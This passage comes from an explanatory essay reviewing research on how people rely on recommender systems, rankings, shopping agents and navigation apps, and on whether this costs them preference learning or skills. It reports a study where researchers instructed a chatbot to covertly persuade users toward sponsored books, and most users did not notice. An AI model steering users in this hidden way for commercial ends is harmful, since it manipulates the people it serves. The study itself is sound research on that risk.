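Banker and Khetani tested this explanation by asking 120 people to imagine a muscle injury that still hurt and to choose among five treatments. The software always recommended a physician for $50 and a physiotherapist for $120. They treated the physiotherapist as the inferior choice for two reasons. Medical guidance is to see a physician about continued pain, and only 4% of a separate group chose the physiotherapist without a recommendation. Some participants first practised by choosing between every pair of treatments, which made them feel more knowledgeable. Banker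 and Khetani also told some participants that the algorithm was highly developed and others that it was in early testing.

Among people who had not practised, 21% (about seven people) chose the physiotherapist when the algorithm sounded expert and 4% (about one person) when it sounded unfinished. Among those who had practised, the figures were 3% and 7%. The pattern fits the explanation, but it fell just short of statistical significance. The effect on how often people chose either of the two recommended treatments was significant, but that measure includes choosing the physician, which was not a mistake.

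In a final experiment, 200 people saw recommendations only for inferior chargers. Some first read an article warning that people often believe false information online. On a suspicious-looking website, the warning reduced the share who chose an inferior charger from 35% to 18%, but on an ordinary website it made no clear difference. People rated the suspicious site as less expert, yet its appearance alone did not significantly reduce how often they followed its recommendations. Belief in a site's expertise is therefore unlikely to fully explain why people follow inferior recommendations.

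Social pressure may also lead people to follow bad recommendations. Liel and Zalmanson's *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* reports four studies in which 1,445 online workers did simple image-classification tasks, and substantial percentages followed the AI's wrong answers. A belief that the AI knew better is a less convincing explanation when tasks are easy, so the researchers suggest that the workers felt they ought to follow an algorithm their employer had approved. Participants in a shopping experiment may similarly feel that the experimenters expect them to use the recommendation.

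As with the predicted ratings in the sitcom experiment, people may also take a recommendation as evidence of quality, such as how long a charger lasts. The results show that people will give up a visibly better option on an algorithm's advice, but they don't measure how often real shops give such bad advice.

### When people reject good advice

Other experiments have found the opposite mistake, in which people reject an algorithm that outperforms a human. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people chose whether their pay would depend on the forecasts of a statistical algorithm or those of a human. Beforehand, participants had watched the algorithm make forecasts, the human make them, both or neither. People who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than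 in a person who made the same mistake. The researchers call this algorithm aversion.

The two sets of results are compatible, because people saw the algorithm's errors in the forecasting studies but not in the charger experiments. People are more likely to reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, and more likely to over-rely on it when its mistakes are hard to discover, as many shopping mistakes are. Someone who pays $31 for a charger that works may never learn that an identical one cost $25.

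Whether people follow a recommendation also depends on the type of product. The University of Virginia's *When Algorithms Recommend Products, Do You Listen?* describes research by Luca Cian and Chiara Longoni, who found that shoppers willingly followed algorithms for things they needed but tended to avoid them for things they bought for pleasure. Perhaps people think an algorithm can compare battery lives but doubt that it can judge a perfume.

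Suspicion can also make people resist recommendations. In *When Personalization Backfires*, Zhong and Deng (2026) showed 200 people identical reviews, described either as an overall summary or as filtered to match the reader's preferences. Describing the reviews as filtered made readers less confident in their decisions, apparently because they wondered what had been left out. Banker and Khetani cite an earlier experiment in which recommending a plainly inferior product made people choose the better one more often, though that recommendation came from human experts.

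### Rankings that serve the shop

Shops can also influence customers through the order in which they list products. Human and Jones (2024), of the Behavioural Insights Team, studied this for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in *Testing the impact of algorithmic rankings on consumer choice*. They asked 8,009 people what they wanted in a pair of headphones and how much they would pay, then sent them to a simulated shop with 432 products.

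The researchers randomly assigned people to eight versions of the shop, which used four rankings. One ranking was random. A consumer-focused ranking started with the products that best matched the person's stated preferences and budget, and a commercially focused one favoured more expensive products that still broadly matched. An income-based ranking selected price levels according to household income and did not use preferences. The remaining versions added features such as "sponsored" labels or a button for sorting by price.

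The researchers also calculated which product best matched each person's answers. The table shows how often people chose that product and how their average spending compared with its price.

| Ranking | Chose the best match | Average spending compared with the best match |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.6% | £15.60 less |
| Consumer-focused | 19.3% | £3.41 more |
| Commercially focused | 6.6% | £7.96 more |
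| Income-based | 1.5% | £17.17 more |

The consumer-focused ranking had an advantage because the researchers used its formula to define the best match. That formula could also miss things people cared about. When the researchers showed participants the best match they had passed over, 43% preferred to keep their own choice. The figure for the income-based ranking is hard to compare with the others because only that version of the shop had no spending limit. Participants didn't spend real money in any version.

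People who used the commercially focused ranking spent more and found worse matches than people who used the consumer-focused one. Whether they relied on it too much, though, depends on what they would have chosen by themselves. The random ranking is closer to searching alone, and people found more good matches with the commercial ranking than with the random one. People spent less in the random shop, but that wasn't always a benefit. Of those who had spent less than the price of their best match, 70% said they would switch to that match. For many people, following the commercial ranking may have been better than searching without help.

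Participants had little idea which kind of ranking they were using, and 73% found the shop trustworthy under each of the four rankings. "Sponsored" labels reduced the share of people who chose a product in a labelled position from 38% to 30%, but had almost no effect on overspending.

Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, used real money and gave people time to learn how two rankings behaved. The products were lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10 with different probabilities. Schleef first measured each person's attitude to risk by asking what guaranteed payment they would want in place of an even chance of $10 or nothing. The software used the answer to estimate how much each lottery was worth to that person.

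One algorithm ranked lotteries by their value to the subject. The other served an imaginary platform that had to pay the winnings, and gave each lottery this score:

platform score = value to the subject, on a scale from 0 to 1 − average payout ÷ $10

Suppose a cautious subject values a payment of $5 at 0.71 on this scale. Lottery A always pays $5, while lottery B pays $5 or $10 with equal probability, so B never pays less. B is worth about 0.85 to the subject, so the subject-serving algorithm puts it first. Under the platform's formula, A scores 0.71 − 0.50 = 0.21 and B scores 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10, so A ranks first.

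In each round, the algorithm ranked 20 lotteries and displayed the top ten. The 284 subjects in the analysis played ten rounds with each algorithm. They knew when the algorithm changed but not what either one was designed to do.

Subjects adapted to the platform-serving ranking by choosing the top lottery less often, in 21.3% of rounds compared with 44.6% under the other ranking, and by going about two places further down the list on average. Even so, the average value of the chosen lottery for someone neutral towards risk fell from about $6.01 to $5.31. Subjects took about 18 seconds per choice with either ranking.

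Over-reliance may not explain all of this loss, because the platform's algorithm also chose which ten lotteries to leave out. Subjects could reject the top suggestion, but they could not choose a lottery that wasn't listed. Schleef also had no group that chose from an unranked list, so the experiment can't show how subjects would have done without a recommender.

After 20 rounds, Schleef gave each subject $1 and a slider that set the probability of facing each of the two algorithms in ten further rounds. A 50% chance of each was free, and each percentage point away from that cost two cents. On average, subjects paid $0.14 to favour the algorithm that served their interests, enough to raise its probability from 50% to 57%.

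Even this was too much financially. Guaranteeing the better ranking cost the full $1 but raised the expected payout by only about $0.35 compared with even odds of getting it. Subjects may have paid because they found the better ranking's lists easier to use, although they didn't choose any faster with them.

The amounts people paid had almost no relation to how much they gained from the better ranking. Schleef concludes that people do not reliably recognise or price a ranking that serves them, which is a problem for proposals to let users choose their ranking system. The payments are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because paying nothing was the best financial decision for everyone. Even a subject who judged the gains perfectly had no reason to pay more for larger ones. The average payment was positive, which suggests that subjects as a group had some sense of which ranking was better.

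### Assistants that shortlist and agents that buy

In the experiments so far, people looked through a list and made the final choice. A shopping assistant can reduce the list to a few suggestions, and a shopping agent can also place the order.

Several companies now offer such agents. Google's "Buy for Me" buys a product once it meets the user's conditions on price and brand, according to Chen (2026), in *Google Buy for Me Lets Gemini Auto-Purchase*. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) cites guides to Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which can buy items automatically at a target price, and Meta's Muse, which tracks prices. OpenAI announced a rival to Muse called "dots" in September 2026, as Bisaha (2026) reports in *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*. But Amazon blocks other companies' agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide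 How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

People use AI for shopping advice far more than for buying. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday in 2026. That is 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments Stripe processed over the same period a year earlier.

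Assistants can strongly influence a choice even when the user makes it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book through either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when the search page placed those books near the top, and 26.8% when the chatbot merely listed them first. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, the figure rose to 61.2%.

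Fewer than a quarter of people in the persuasion group reported noticing any bias. In another group, the researchers warned people beforehand and labelled the sponsored books, but 55.5% chose one anyway.

The experiment shows how easily a chatbot can steer people, but not that they chose badly, because the sponsored books were no worse than the others on average. The researchers offered everyone $1 in place of their book, and people who had faced active persuasion kept the book about as often as the rest. After learning which books were sponsored, a net 5% or so of the people in the persuasion groups switched from the book to the money. A shop that promoted its most profitable books could do more harm than one that promoted books at random.

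AI agents that choose products on their own can make mistakes much like those of human shoppers. In an example from *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), the language model DeepSeek-R1 picked the best match for a request for a steel frying pan. When the researchers added "Best Seller" and "Amazon's Choice" labels to another pan, the model switched to that one, although neither pan had changed. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) similarly concludes from shopping experiments that agents' choices are "easily bent by superficial cues". Newer models may be harder to mislead, but a user who sees only the finished order is unlikely to notice such a mistake.

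People say they want to check an AI system's work. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) recorded how participants would use a system's help in 392 trials. They chose to verify its work in 58.7% of trials, rejected its help in 29.1% and delegated fully in 12.2%. Even when they reported high trust, they kept control in 79.3% of trials. But these were only intentions, and someone who plans to check every purchase may stop after the first dozen go well.

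Checking an agent at work is also difficult. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites with dark patterns, designs that manipulate users, such as defaults that favour the seller. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised an agent. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and 13 participants said they had to guess why it made its choices. Some were frustrated when the agent picked one of several acceptable products without asking. It asked before placing an order, but by then it had already narrowed the choice.

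Even an agent that predicts Nora's taste perfectly could act against her wishes by buying when it should have asked. She might want the dishwasher it has chosen, but not until payday. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) treats what a user wants and what an agent may do as separate questions. In the study, 15 people judged how far an agent should go in 270 cases.

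## Whether people learn their own tastes when a system chooses for them

Suppose Nora's music service never acts without her permission and picks better tracks than she would have found alone, so following it is not over-reliance. She may still end up knowing less about what she likes than if she had chosen for herself.

People learn many of their tastes by trying things. Nora can't tell from a description whether she will enjoy a director's visual style or a spice she has never eaten, so she has to watch a few of the director's films or taste a few dishes made with the spice. Researchers call this preference learning. It doesn't require a preference shift, since she may be discovering a taste she already had.

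Good recommendations can slow people's learning about their own tastes because the recommendations are often alike. Suppose a music service detects that Nora loves slow piano music and plays her little else. She enjoys nearly every track, but she can't tell whether she likes the piano or the slow tempo, because she always hears them together. If she chose her own music, she would probably try a fast piano piece or a slow guitar piece eventually, enjoy one of them less, and get a better idea of which quality she likes.

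A service that plays her unfamiliar genres might instead teach her more about her tastes than she would learn by replaying the same five albums. *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning* (Rafieian and Zuo, 2025) compares the two ways of choosing in a mathematical model and then in a simulation based on real film ratings.

### How the model represents learning

In the model, every product has two kinds of features. People can see search features, such as a film's genre and running time, before they choose. They discover experience features, such as a surprise ending, only by watching. A person's enjoyment depends on both:

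enjoyment = sum over all features of (person's weight on the feature × amount of the feature in the product) + random variation

The weights are the person's tastes. The random variation averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ.

Nora's weights are fixed, but she is unsure what they are. Her beliefs consist of μ, a list of her best guesses at the weights, and Σ, a table showing how unsure she is of each guess and how her possible errors are related. Suppose she tries a product with features A and gets enjoyment U from it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, gives her new beliefs:

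new Σ = (Σ⁻¹ + AAᵀ/σ²)⁻¹

new μ = new Σ × (Σ⁻¹μ + AU/σ²)

The inverse of Σ measures how much Nora knows. Each product adds to it, but only for the features the product has, and it adds more when the random variation is small. Her new guess is a weighted average of the old one and the latest evidence, just as when she combined her own guess about a film with a site's prediction.

Suppose Nora's best guess is that piano adds nothing to her enjoyment, with a variance of 1, and σ is 0.5. She hears a piece with one unit of piano and no other feature that matters to her, and her enjoyment is 0.8. Her variance falls to 1/(1 + 1/0.25) = 0.2, and her guess rises to 0.2 × 0.8/0.25 = 0.64.

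With two features, what she learns depends on the combinations she hears. Suppose her weights on piano and slow tempo each start with a variance of 1, and guitar doesn't affect how much she likes a song. The table shows how unsure she is about the sum of the two weights (how much she likes slow piano music) and about their difference (which feature she likes more).

| Tracks heard | Variance of the sum | Variance of the difference |
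|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Ten slow piano pieces | 0.02 | 2 |
| Five fast piano pieces and five slow guitar pieces | 0.10 | 0.10 |

After ten slow piano pieces, Nora knows more precisely how much she likes slow piano music than if she had tried the features separately. But she has learned nothing about whether she likes the slowness or the piano more, so she would have to guess which she'd prefer between a fast piano piece and a slow guitar piece.

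### A user who explores and a user who follows

Rafieian and Zuo compare two extreme kinds of user. One explores without a recommender system. Calculating the ideal balance between old favourites and new things would take impractically long, so they assume she follows a simpler rule called Thompson sampling. Each time, she randomly draws one possible set of tastes from her beliefs about what she likes, picks the product that best suits them, and updates her beliefs after trying it. While she is unsure, the draws vary a lot and she tries many different things. As she becomes surer, she settles on what she likes. She can judge products only by their search features, so even if she knew her tastes perfectly, she couldn't pick a film for its surprise ending.

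The other user always takes the system's recommendation. Rafieian and Zuo call her dependent on the system, but she is only relying on it unless this also leaves her worse at choosing without it.

The system also uses Thompson sampling, but it has better information about the products. Other people's ratings reflect the whole experience of a film, including the ending. The system describes each film by a short list of numbers estimated from those ratings, as in the matrix factorisation example with Ana and Ben. It therefore has to learn only a few weights for a new user, while she has to learn one for every feature. But she may start with a better idea of her tastes than the system has.

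Both users learn in the same way from what they consume, so any difference in what they learn must come from consuming different things. The system also has the same goal as the user, so a conflict of interest can't explain any harm in the model.

### When following is sure to pay

The regret from a choice is the amount by which the best available product would have been more enjoyable. Rafieian and Zuo prove that over many choices the user who follows has less total regret, on average, than the user who explores alone. The difference is at least:

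gT − √(2σ²rHT)

- g is the average difference in enjoyment between the best product for the user and the best one she could identify from search features if she knew her tastes perfectly.
- T is the number of choices.
- σ is the standard deviation of the random variation in enjoyment.
- r is the number of weights the system has to learn about each user.
- H is the Shannon entropy of the system's initial beliefs about which product is best for the user. It is 0 if the system has already identified that product, and ln N if all N products seem equally likely.

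The term gT is the exploring user's loss from not seeing experience features in advance. The square root is the most that the following user can lose, on average, while the system learns her tastes. The first grows in proportion to the number of choices and the second only with its square root, so the following user eventually loses less whenever g is above zero.

Rafieian and Zuo take σ = 0.5 and r = 40 from earlier work on film recommendation. Suppose there are 1,000 films and the system starts with no information about which is best, so H is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The square root is then about 11.75 × √T. If enjoyment is measured in stars, following is sure to be worthwhile over 250 choices when g is above about 0.74 stars, and over 1,000 choices when it is above about 0.37. Making 1,000 choices would take 19 years at one film a week, or 50 days at 20 songs a day.

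These figures are conservative because they are based on an exploring user who already knows her tastes perfectly and a system that starts out knowing nothing about her. A user who is still learning what she likes would lose more by exploring, so following the system's recommendations could become worthwhile much sooner.

How soon following recommendations becomes worthwhile also depends on how much of a product is hidden until people use it. Suppose search features and experience features contribute independently to enjoyment of the 1,000 films, and each contribution is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 stars. Then g is about 0.67 stars, and following recommendations is sure to be worthwhile after about 310 choices. If the standard deviation for experience features is only 0.1 stars, g falls to about 0.03 stars, and following is sure to be worthwhile only after more than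 130,000 choices. Phone chargers are closer to this second case, because their price and capacity are printed on the box.

Dependence can therefore be rational. Other explanations of why people depend on algorithms are that searching takes effort or that short-term and long-term wants conflict. In this model, a user with neither problem still does better by always following the system's recommendations, because the system has better information.

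The guarantee covers only enjoyment, and only while the system remains available and works toward the user's goals. A user who expects to lose access, or who suspects that the company will start promoting its most profitable products, has a reason to keep learning her own tastes, but the formula omits this reason. The proof also assumes that she never tires of the best product, and in practice boredom would reduce the gain.

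### Choosing without the system

Rafieian and Zuo define counterfactual regret to measure what a user gives up by following the system's recommendations. It is the regret she would have if the system were unavailable for one choice and she had to rely on what she had learned while following it.

Suppose the best film available tonight would give Nora five stars' worth of enjoyment, and the system recommends one that would give her 4.5. After a year of following the system, she would pick a 3.5-star film on her own. If she had spent that year exploring alone, she would pick a 4-star film. Her regret is 0.5 if she follows the recommendation, but her counterfactual regret, which is her regret if she chooses for herself, is 1.5. It would be 1 if she had explored, so a year of following the system has made her own choices half a star worse. This would make her dependent in the stricter sense.

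The simulation used about a million MovieLens ratings, covering 6,040 users and 3,706 films. Rafieian and Zuo selected 400 people who had each rated more than 420 films and set aside 20 of each person's films as a test. Because each person had rated all 20, they could compare any algorithm's choice with the person's favourite without estimating ratings. For search features they used each film's average rating and users' 50 most common tags, such as "great ending" and "good soundtrack".

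They first kept the films in the order people had actually rated them and tested how well each method chose among the 20. The recommender system soon did better than a simulated user who knew her own weights on all 51 features from the start. It helped people with moderately unusual tastes the most. The average rating was already a good guide for people with mainstream tastes, and other users' ratings were little help to people with very unusual tastes.

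This comparison probably makes the recommender look better than it is. A real viewer can watch the trailer, recognise the director or ask a friend, while the simulated user had only tags and an average. Rafieian and Zuo got similar results when they replaced the 50 tags with 20 features that combined information from all the tags, but these features still contain only what tags can express.

They then let the simulated users choose what to watch from the films that the real person had rated, except the 20 test films. All users began with the belief that only the average rating mattered. The beliefs of users who explored moved away from this starting point faster than those of users who followed the system. The same was true when both groups instead began with the knowledge that an exploring user would have after 40, 80 or 120 films.

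A larger change in beliefs isn't necessarily a more accurate one, so the test choices are better evidence. Users who followed the system had the lowest regret while they had its help. When they had to choose alone, their regret was consistently higher than that of users who had explored all along. Rafieian and Zuo show this gap in a graph but don't report its size in stars, so it's hard to judge how much it would matter to a viewer. The simulation may understate the gap, because both kinds of user had to choose from the same few hundred films. On a real service, what they watch could differ much more.

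### Withholding some of the recommendations

Rafieian and Zuo also simulated a system that was unavailable at random, so users sometimes had to choose for themselves. When it was unavailable 30% of the time, users' regret was close to that of users who always followed it, and their counterfactual regret was close to that of users who always explored. Some versions of this policy did better than always exploring on both measures.

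In the slow piano example, a few independent choices remove most of the uncertainty about which feature Nora likes more. If she hears ten slow piano pieces, the variance of the difference between her two weights stays at 2. If she chooses three of the ten herself, say two fast piano pieces and one slow guitar piece, it falls to about 0.29. Splitting all ten tracks between the two features would reduce it to 0.10. Three independent choices therefore remove about 86% of the variance, compared with 95% for ten, and the service still picks the other seven tracks.

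Users could adopt this policy without any help from the company by ignoring the recommendations on some evenings.

### What the simulation leaves out

The ratings came from real people, but the users' choices and learning were simulated. Thompson sampling explores efficiently, and some people explore much less. Someone who dislikes the first two jazz records they hear may avoid jazz for years and never find out they would have loved the third. A recommender could teach such a person more about their tastes than they would learn alone, so the comparison with an efficient explorer may exaggerate what users lose by following recommendations.

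Rafieian and Zuo also assume that people learn about their tastes only by consuming things. But a service could tell Nora that nearly all her favourites are slow piano pieces, a friend could point it out, or she could notice a pattern in what the service recommends. Each of these would reduce what she loses by following the service's recommendations, and the service could do the first without withholding anything.

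The model treats true tastes as fixed, so the user always has a right answer to learn. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) models users whose tastes shift in response to what they see. It describes an algorithm that keeps their tastes roughly where they started, if the service has a wide enough range of content and enough information about their initial preferences. Such an algorithm would keep Nora's tastes stable but might not help her learn what they are. If her tastes did shift, counterfactual regret would no longer have a single meaning, because her choices could be good by her new tastes and poor by her old ones.

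No field experiment has tested the model's predictions about learning, and Rafieian and Zuo suggest a long randomised one. Field trials of personalisation tend not to measure this kind of learning. *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization*, for example, reports a trial with 7,750 Indian children using an English-learning app. Personalised recommendations raised engagement by 60% in the section of the app that used them, and by 14% across the whole app. The children responded to the recommendations, but the trial doesn't show whether they became better or worse at picking stories for themselves. To find that out, researchers would need to take the recommendations away and compare the children's choices with those of a group that never had them.

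### Learning about invented creatures

An experiment with people provides some evidence on how personalisation affects learning, although it did not concern their tastes. In *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner (2025) asked people to learn eight categories of invented creatures that differed in six visual features, such as brightness and curvature. Because the creatures were invented, nobody could have had prior opinions about them.

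In the learning phase, people saw 128 creatures one at a time, with the features hidden behind grey boxes that they could click to open. The researchers compared five groups:

- A control group saw all eight categories equally often and had to look at every feature.
- An active-learning group chose which categories to study and which features to look at.
- Three personalised groups saw creatures that an algorithm had selected. In one of them, each creature's features also appeared in order of how often the person had looked at them before.

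The algorithm was a simplified version of YouTube's published recommender. YouTube's version looked for videos that the user was likely to watch, while this one looked for creatures on which the person was likely to open many features. For each feature, it estimated the probability that the person would look at it:

probability = (1 + times the person has looked at the feature) ÷ (2 + creatures seen so far)

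For someone who had looked at brightness on eight of the first ten creatures, the estimate would be 9/12, or 0.75. The algorithm used these estimates to predict how many features the person would open on each of 32 possible creatures. It shortlisted the 12 with the highest predictions and picked one at random, giving those ranked higher a greater chance.

Afterwards, everyone sorted new creatures into categories and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The researchers recruited 343 people and kept 200 for the main analysis, with 20 in each of the five groups for each of two sets of categories, according to *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds* (Dolan, 2025).

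People in the personalised groups saw a narrower range of categories than the control group and looked at fewer features. The active-learning group, which could have been just as selective, studied the eight categories almost evenly.

The evidence on accuracy is more mixed. The main measure compared each person's whole pattern of answers, including which categories they confused with each other, with a perfect score. A simpler measure was the share of correct answers. The table gives Bayes factors, which are how many times more likely the results are if personalisation made people less accurate than if it made no difference. By convention, a value above about 3 is substantial evidence of lower accuracy, above 10 is strong evidence, and below about 1/3 is substantial evidence of no difference. Each range covers the three personalised groups, compared with the control group.

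| Set of categories | Pattern of answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| First main set | 3.7 to 10.7 | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| Second main set | 6.5 to 29.5 | 3.4 to 10.2 |
| Additional set | 0.31 to 0.37 | 0.21 to 0.29 |

Personalisation distorted the pattern of people's answers in both main sets, but the evidence that it reduced the share of correct answers is clear only in the second. The additional set was a poor test because it was so difficult that even the control group kept confusing neighbouring categories. In a separate task, people judged whether two creatures belonged to the same category, and the researchers found no clear sign that personalisation made them less accurate.

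The active-learning group did about as well as the control group, so people can direct their own learning without forming a distorted picture, at least in a task like this one. The problem seems to come from what the algorithm selected, not from the freedom to skip things.

Dolan reports that people in the personalised groups were often very confident when they were wrong, particularly about creatures from categories they had rarely or never seen. They assigned these to familiar categories instead of recognising that the creatures might belong to a new one. The pattern was less clear in the additional set of categories, where people were more confident overall.

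*The effects of personalization on category learning* (Bahg, Day and colleagues, 2022), an earlier report on this research, offers a possible explanation. People who have looked at only some of a creature's features may assume the rest resemble what they have already seen. An unfamiliar creature with a familiar brightness would then look like a member of a category they know, and they would feel sure of their answer.

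### From creatures to tastes

The experiment does not show that recommender systems stop people from learning what they like. The researchers could mark an answer as wrong because they had defined the category each creature belonged to, but no one can mark a person's enjoyment of jazz as wrong. People also get direct feedback on their tastes every time they enjoy or dislike something. The experiment's algorithm selected creatures to attract clicks, while Rafieian and Zuo's system selects films that the user will enjoy.

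The results are more relevant to what people learn about the world from a feed than to what they learn about their own tastes. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* similarly reports that personalised, engagement-based ranking of social media content led people to form less accurate beliefs.

The experiment supports one step in the argument about tastes, that people learn less about whatever a selective system leaves out. But it also casts doubt on the assumption in Rafieian and Zuo's model that people know how unsure they are about things they haven't tried. In the model, after ten slow piano pieces, Nora knows how unsure she is about fast piano music, and this uncertainty leads her to try it once she has to choose for herself. Participants in the experiment, however, were often confident about categories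 of creatures they had never seen. If people are similarly overconfident about music they have never tried, Nora might feel certain that she dislikes anything fast. She would then pick slow piano music even on days when the service recommended nothing, and withholding 30% of the recommendations would teach her much less than the simulation predicts.

Whether Nora would be overconfident may depend on whether she realises that the service is filtering what she hears. In Zhong and Deng's experiment, participants became less confident when they were told that the reviews they read were filtered. The people learning about the creatures, according to Dolan, were unaware of how much the algorithm had hidden from them. Reminding Nora that the service plays only a small part of its catalogue might therefore make her more willing to explore, but neither experiment tested that.

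## Whether people lose everyday skills

A recommender system that finds things for people may leave them out of practice at finding things themselves, even if they still know what they like. For example, someone who hasn't put together a playlist in years may know her own taste in music but have forgotten how to find songs that suit a party. The most direct evidence on everyday skills comes from studies of navigation apps.

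### What counts as losing a skill

Deskilling is the loss of an ability a person once had, because a tool now does the work that kept it in practice. Several other things look like it. Suppose four drivers start using a navigation app on every trip. A researcher scores each of them out of 20 for crossing an unfamiliar town without it, once before they get the app and again ten years later.

| Driver | Before the app | Ten years later |
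|---|---|---|
| Nora | 15 | 9 |
| Omar | 4 | 4 |
| Priya | 15 | 15 |
| Sam | 15 | 11 |

If lack of practice explains Nora's fall, the app has deskilled her. Omar got the app when he was learning to drive and never learned to navigate, so he had little skill to lose. He is still dependent on the app if he would have reached 15 without it. Priya keeps up her skill by hiking with a map, but chooses to use the app in the car because it warns her of traffic jams. Sam, a courier, stopped memorising streets and put the effort into planning his deliveries. He has lost some skill at navigation but become far better at planning, which may be worth more to him.

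A company that recorded only how often people used the app would see four equally heavy users. Writers on the subject also tend not to distinguish some of these cases. *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation* (Schuster and Lazar, 2024), for example, uses "deskilling" both for people who drive a manual car badly because they never learned and for people who drive one badly because they haven't done it for years. The difference matters because someone who is out of practice may need only a few weekends to recover the skill, while someone who never learned needs lessons.

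### Why the test has to be unaided

Nora and Priya would both arrive on time with the app running. To tell them apart, a researcher needs an unaided test, which measures performance after the tool is removed.

A single unaided test is still not enough, because Nora's score of 9 doesn't show that she used to do better. An earlier score would help, but scores can also fall because people get older or because the second town is harder. A randomised comparison can separate the app's effect from these other causes. Suppose a researcher tests a group of experienced drivers, tells a random half to give up the app for a year, and then tests everyone again. The average score falls from 15 to 12 among those who kept the app and from 15 to 14 among those who gave it up. The other causes probably lowered both groups' scores by about one point, and the app lowered the first group's by another two.

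The earlier scores also show whether people lost a skill or failed to gain one. If the researcher had tested new drivers, their scores might have risen from 4 to 5 with the app and from 4 to 10 without it. The app would have made a large difference even though no one lost any skill.

The test also has to take place somewhere unfamiliar. Otherwise it measures people's knowledge of a particular town rather than their ability to find their way around a new one.

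### Learning less on a guided route

Most experiments on navigation have measured knowledge of a particular place. In an early experiment by Ishikawa and others (2008), people walked six routes. One group used a GPS device, another used paper maps, and a third used no aid but had already walked each route once with an experimenter. At the end of each route, everyone pointed towards the start and drew the path they had taken. The GPS group did worse at both tasks than the unaided group. Some of that gap may be because the unaided group had seen each route twice.

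Researchers have suggested several reasons why people learn less when a device guides them. One is that they have to divide their attention between the screen and the street. Another is that they do not need to keep track of where they are, so they may not notice landmarks or work out how one street relates to another.

These experiments don't show a loss of skill. A visitor who learns little about Lisbon while using GPS may still learn the streets of Porto well the next day without it. To show that GPS affects the skill itself, researchers have to find a difference when everyone navigates without it.

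### Fifty drivers and two mazes

In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) looked for such a difference in 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove at least four days a week in Montreal. They asked detailed questions about past habits to estimate each person's lifetime hours of GPS use, then tested everyone, without GPS, in two computer mazes.

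The mazes distinguish two ways of finding things. Someone who uses spatial memory learns how places relate to each other, for example that an object is a little to the right of some pyramids. Someone who uses a stimulus-response strategy learns what to do at a certain point, such as going left when they see the pyramids. Following a navigation app is more like using a stimulus-response strategy.

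In one maze, 12 paths led out from a centre surrounded by landmarks. The computer showed the paths in pairs, and people learned which path in each pair had an object at the end. It then re-paired the paths without moving the objects. People who remembered where an object lay among the landmarks could still find it, but those who had learned to go left might now take the wrong path. People had two trials with the new pairs, so their results on the second also depended on whether they had learned from their mistakes in the first.

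The other maze had eight paths. After learning it, people drew a map and described how they had found the objects. The researchers used the maps and descriptions to determine how many landmarks people had noticed and used.

About three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot invited everyone back for a follow-up they hadn't originally planned. Many of the students had moved away, and only 13 people returned. The table shows some of the correlations between GPS use and performance. A dagger marks those the researchers counted as statistically significant.

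| Measure | Lifetime GPS hours and score (50 drivers) | GPS hours since the first test and change in score (13 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of learning: trials needed in the 12-path maze | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| First trial with new pairs | −0.22 † | 0.05 |
| Second trial with new pairs | −0.08 | −0.68 † |
| Map drawing | −0.22 † | −0.52 † |
| Landmarks used | −0.21 † | −0.32 † |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.26 † | −0.57 |

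Heavier GPS users drew poorer maps and used fewer landmarks in both parts of the study. The correlations among the 50 drivers are small. A correlation of −0.22 means differences in GPS use account for about 5% of the differences in score. Heavier users learned the mazes as quickly as everyone else.

The evidence is also less secure than the daggers suggest. With 50 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.28 to pass the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, and none of the correlations with lifetime GPS hours does. Dahmani and Bohbot used a one-sided resampling test, which is easier to pass. They compared three measures of GPS habits with 11 measures of performance, and 9 of the 33 correlations passed. Chance alone would usually produce fewer, but some of the nine could still be flukes.

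In the follow-up, a correlation has to be at least about 0.60 in either direction to be statistically significant, because the sample was small and the researchers adjusted for two other variables. Only one of the correlations with hours of GPS use is that strong. The correlations with changes in how often people relied on GPS were somewhat stronger. People whose reliance grew the most tended to draw worse maps than before (−0.64), notice fewer landmarks (−0.67) and need more trials to learn the 12-path maze (0.62).

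The results for the re-paired paths are not very consistent. Lifetime GPS use was associated with poorer performance on the first trial but not the second, while GPS use since the first test was associated with a less favorable change in performance on the second trial but not the first. If GPS gradually weakened spatial memory, it should have affected the same trial in both cases.

The follow-up correlations also do not show by themselves that anyone got worse, because they compare people's changes with each other. If light users had improved because they had seen the mazes before, and heavy users had stayed the same, the correlations would be the same. Heavy users would still be at a disadvantage, but a smaller one than losing an ability.

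### Whether poor navigators use GPS more

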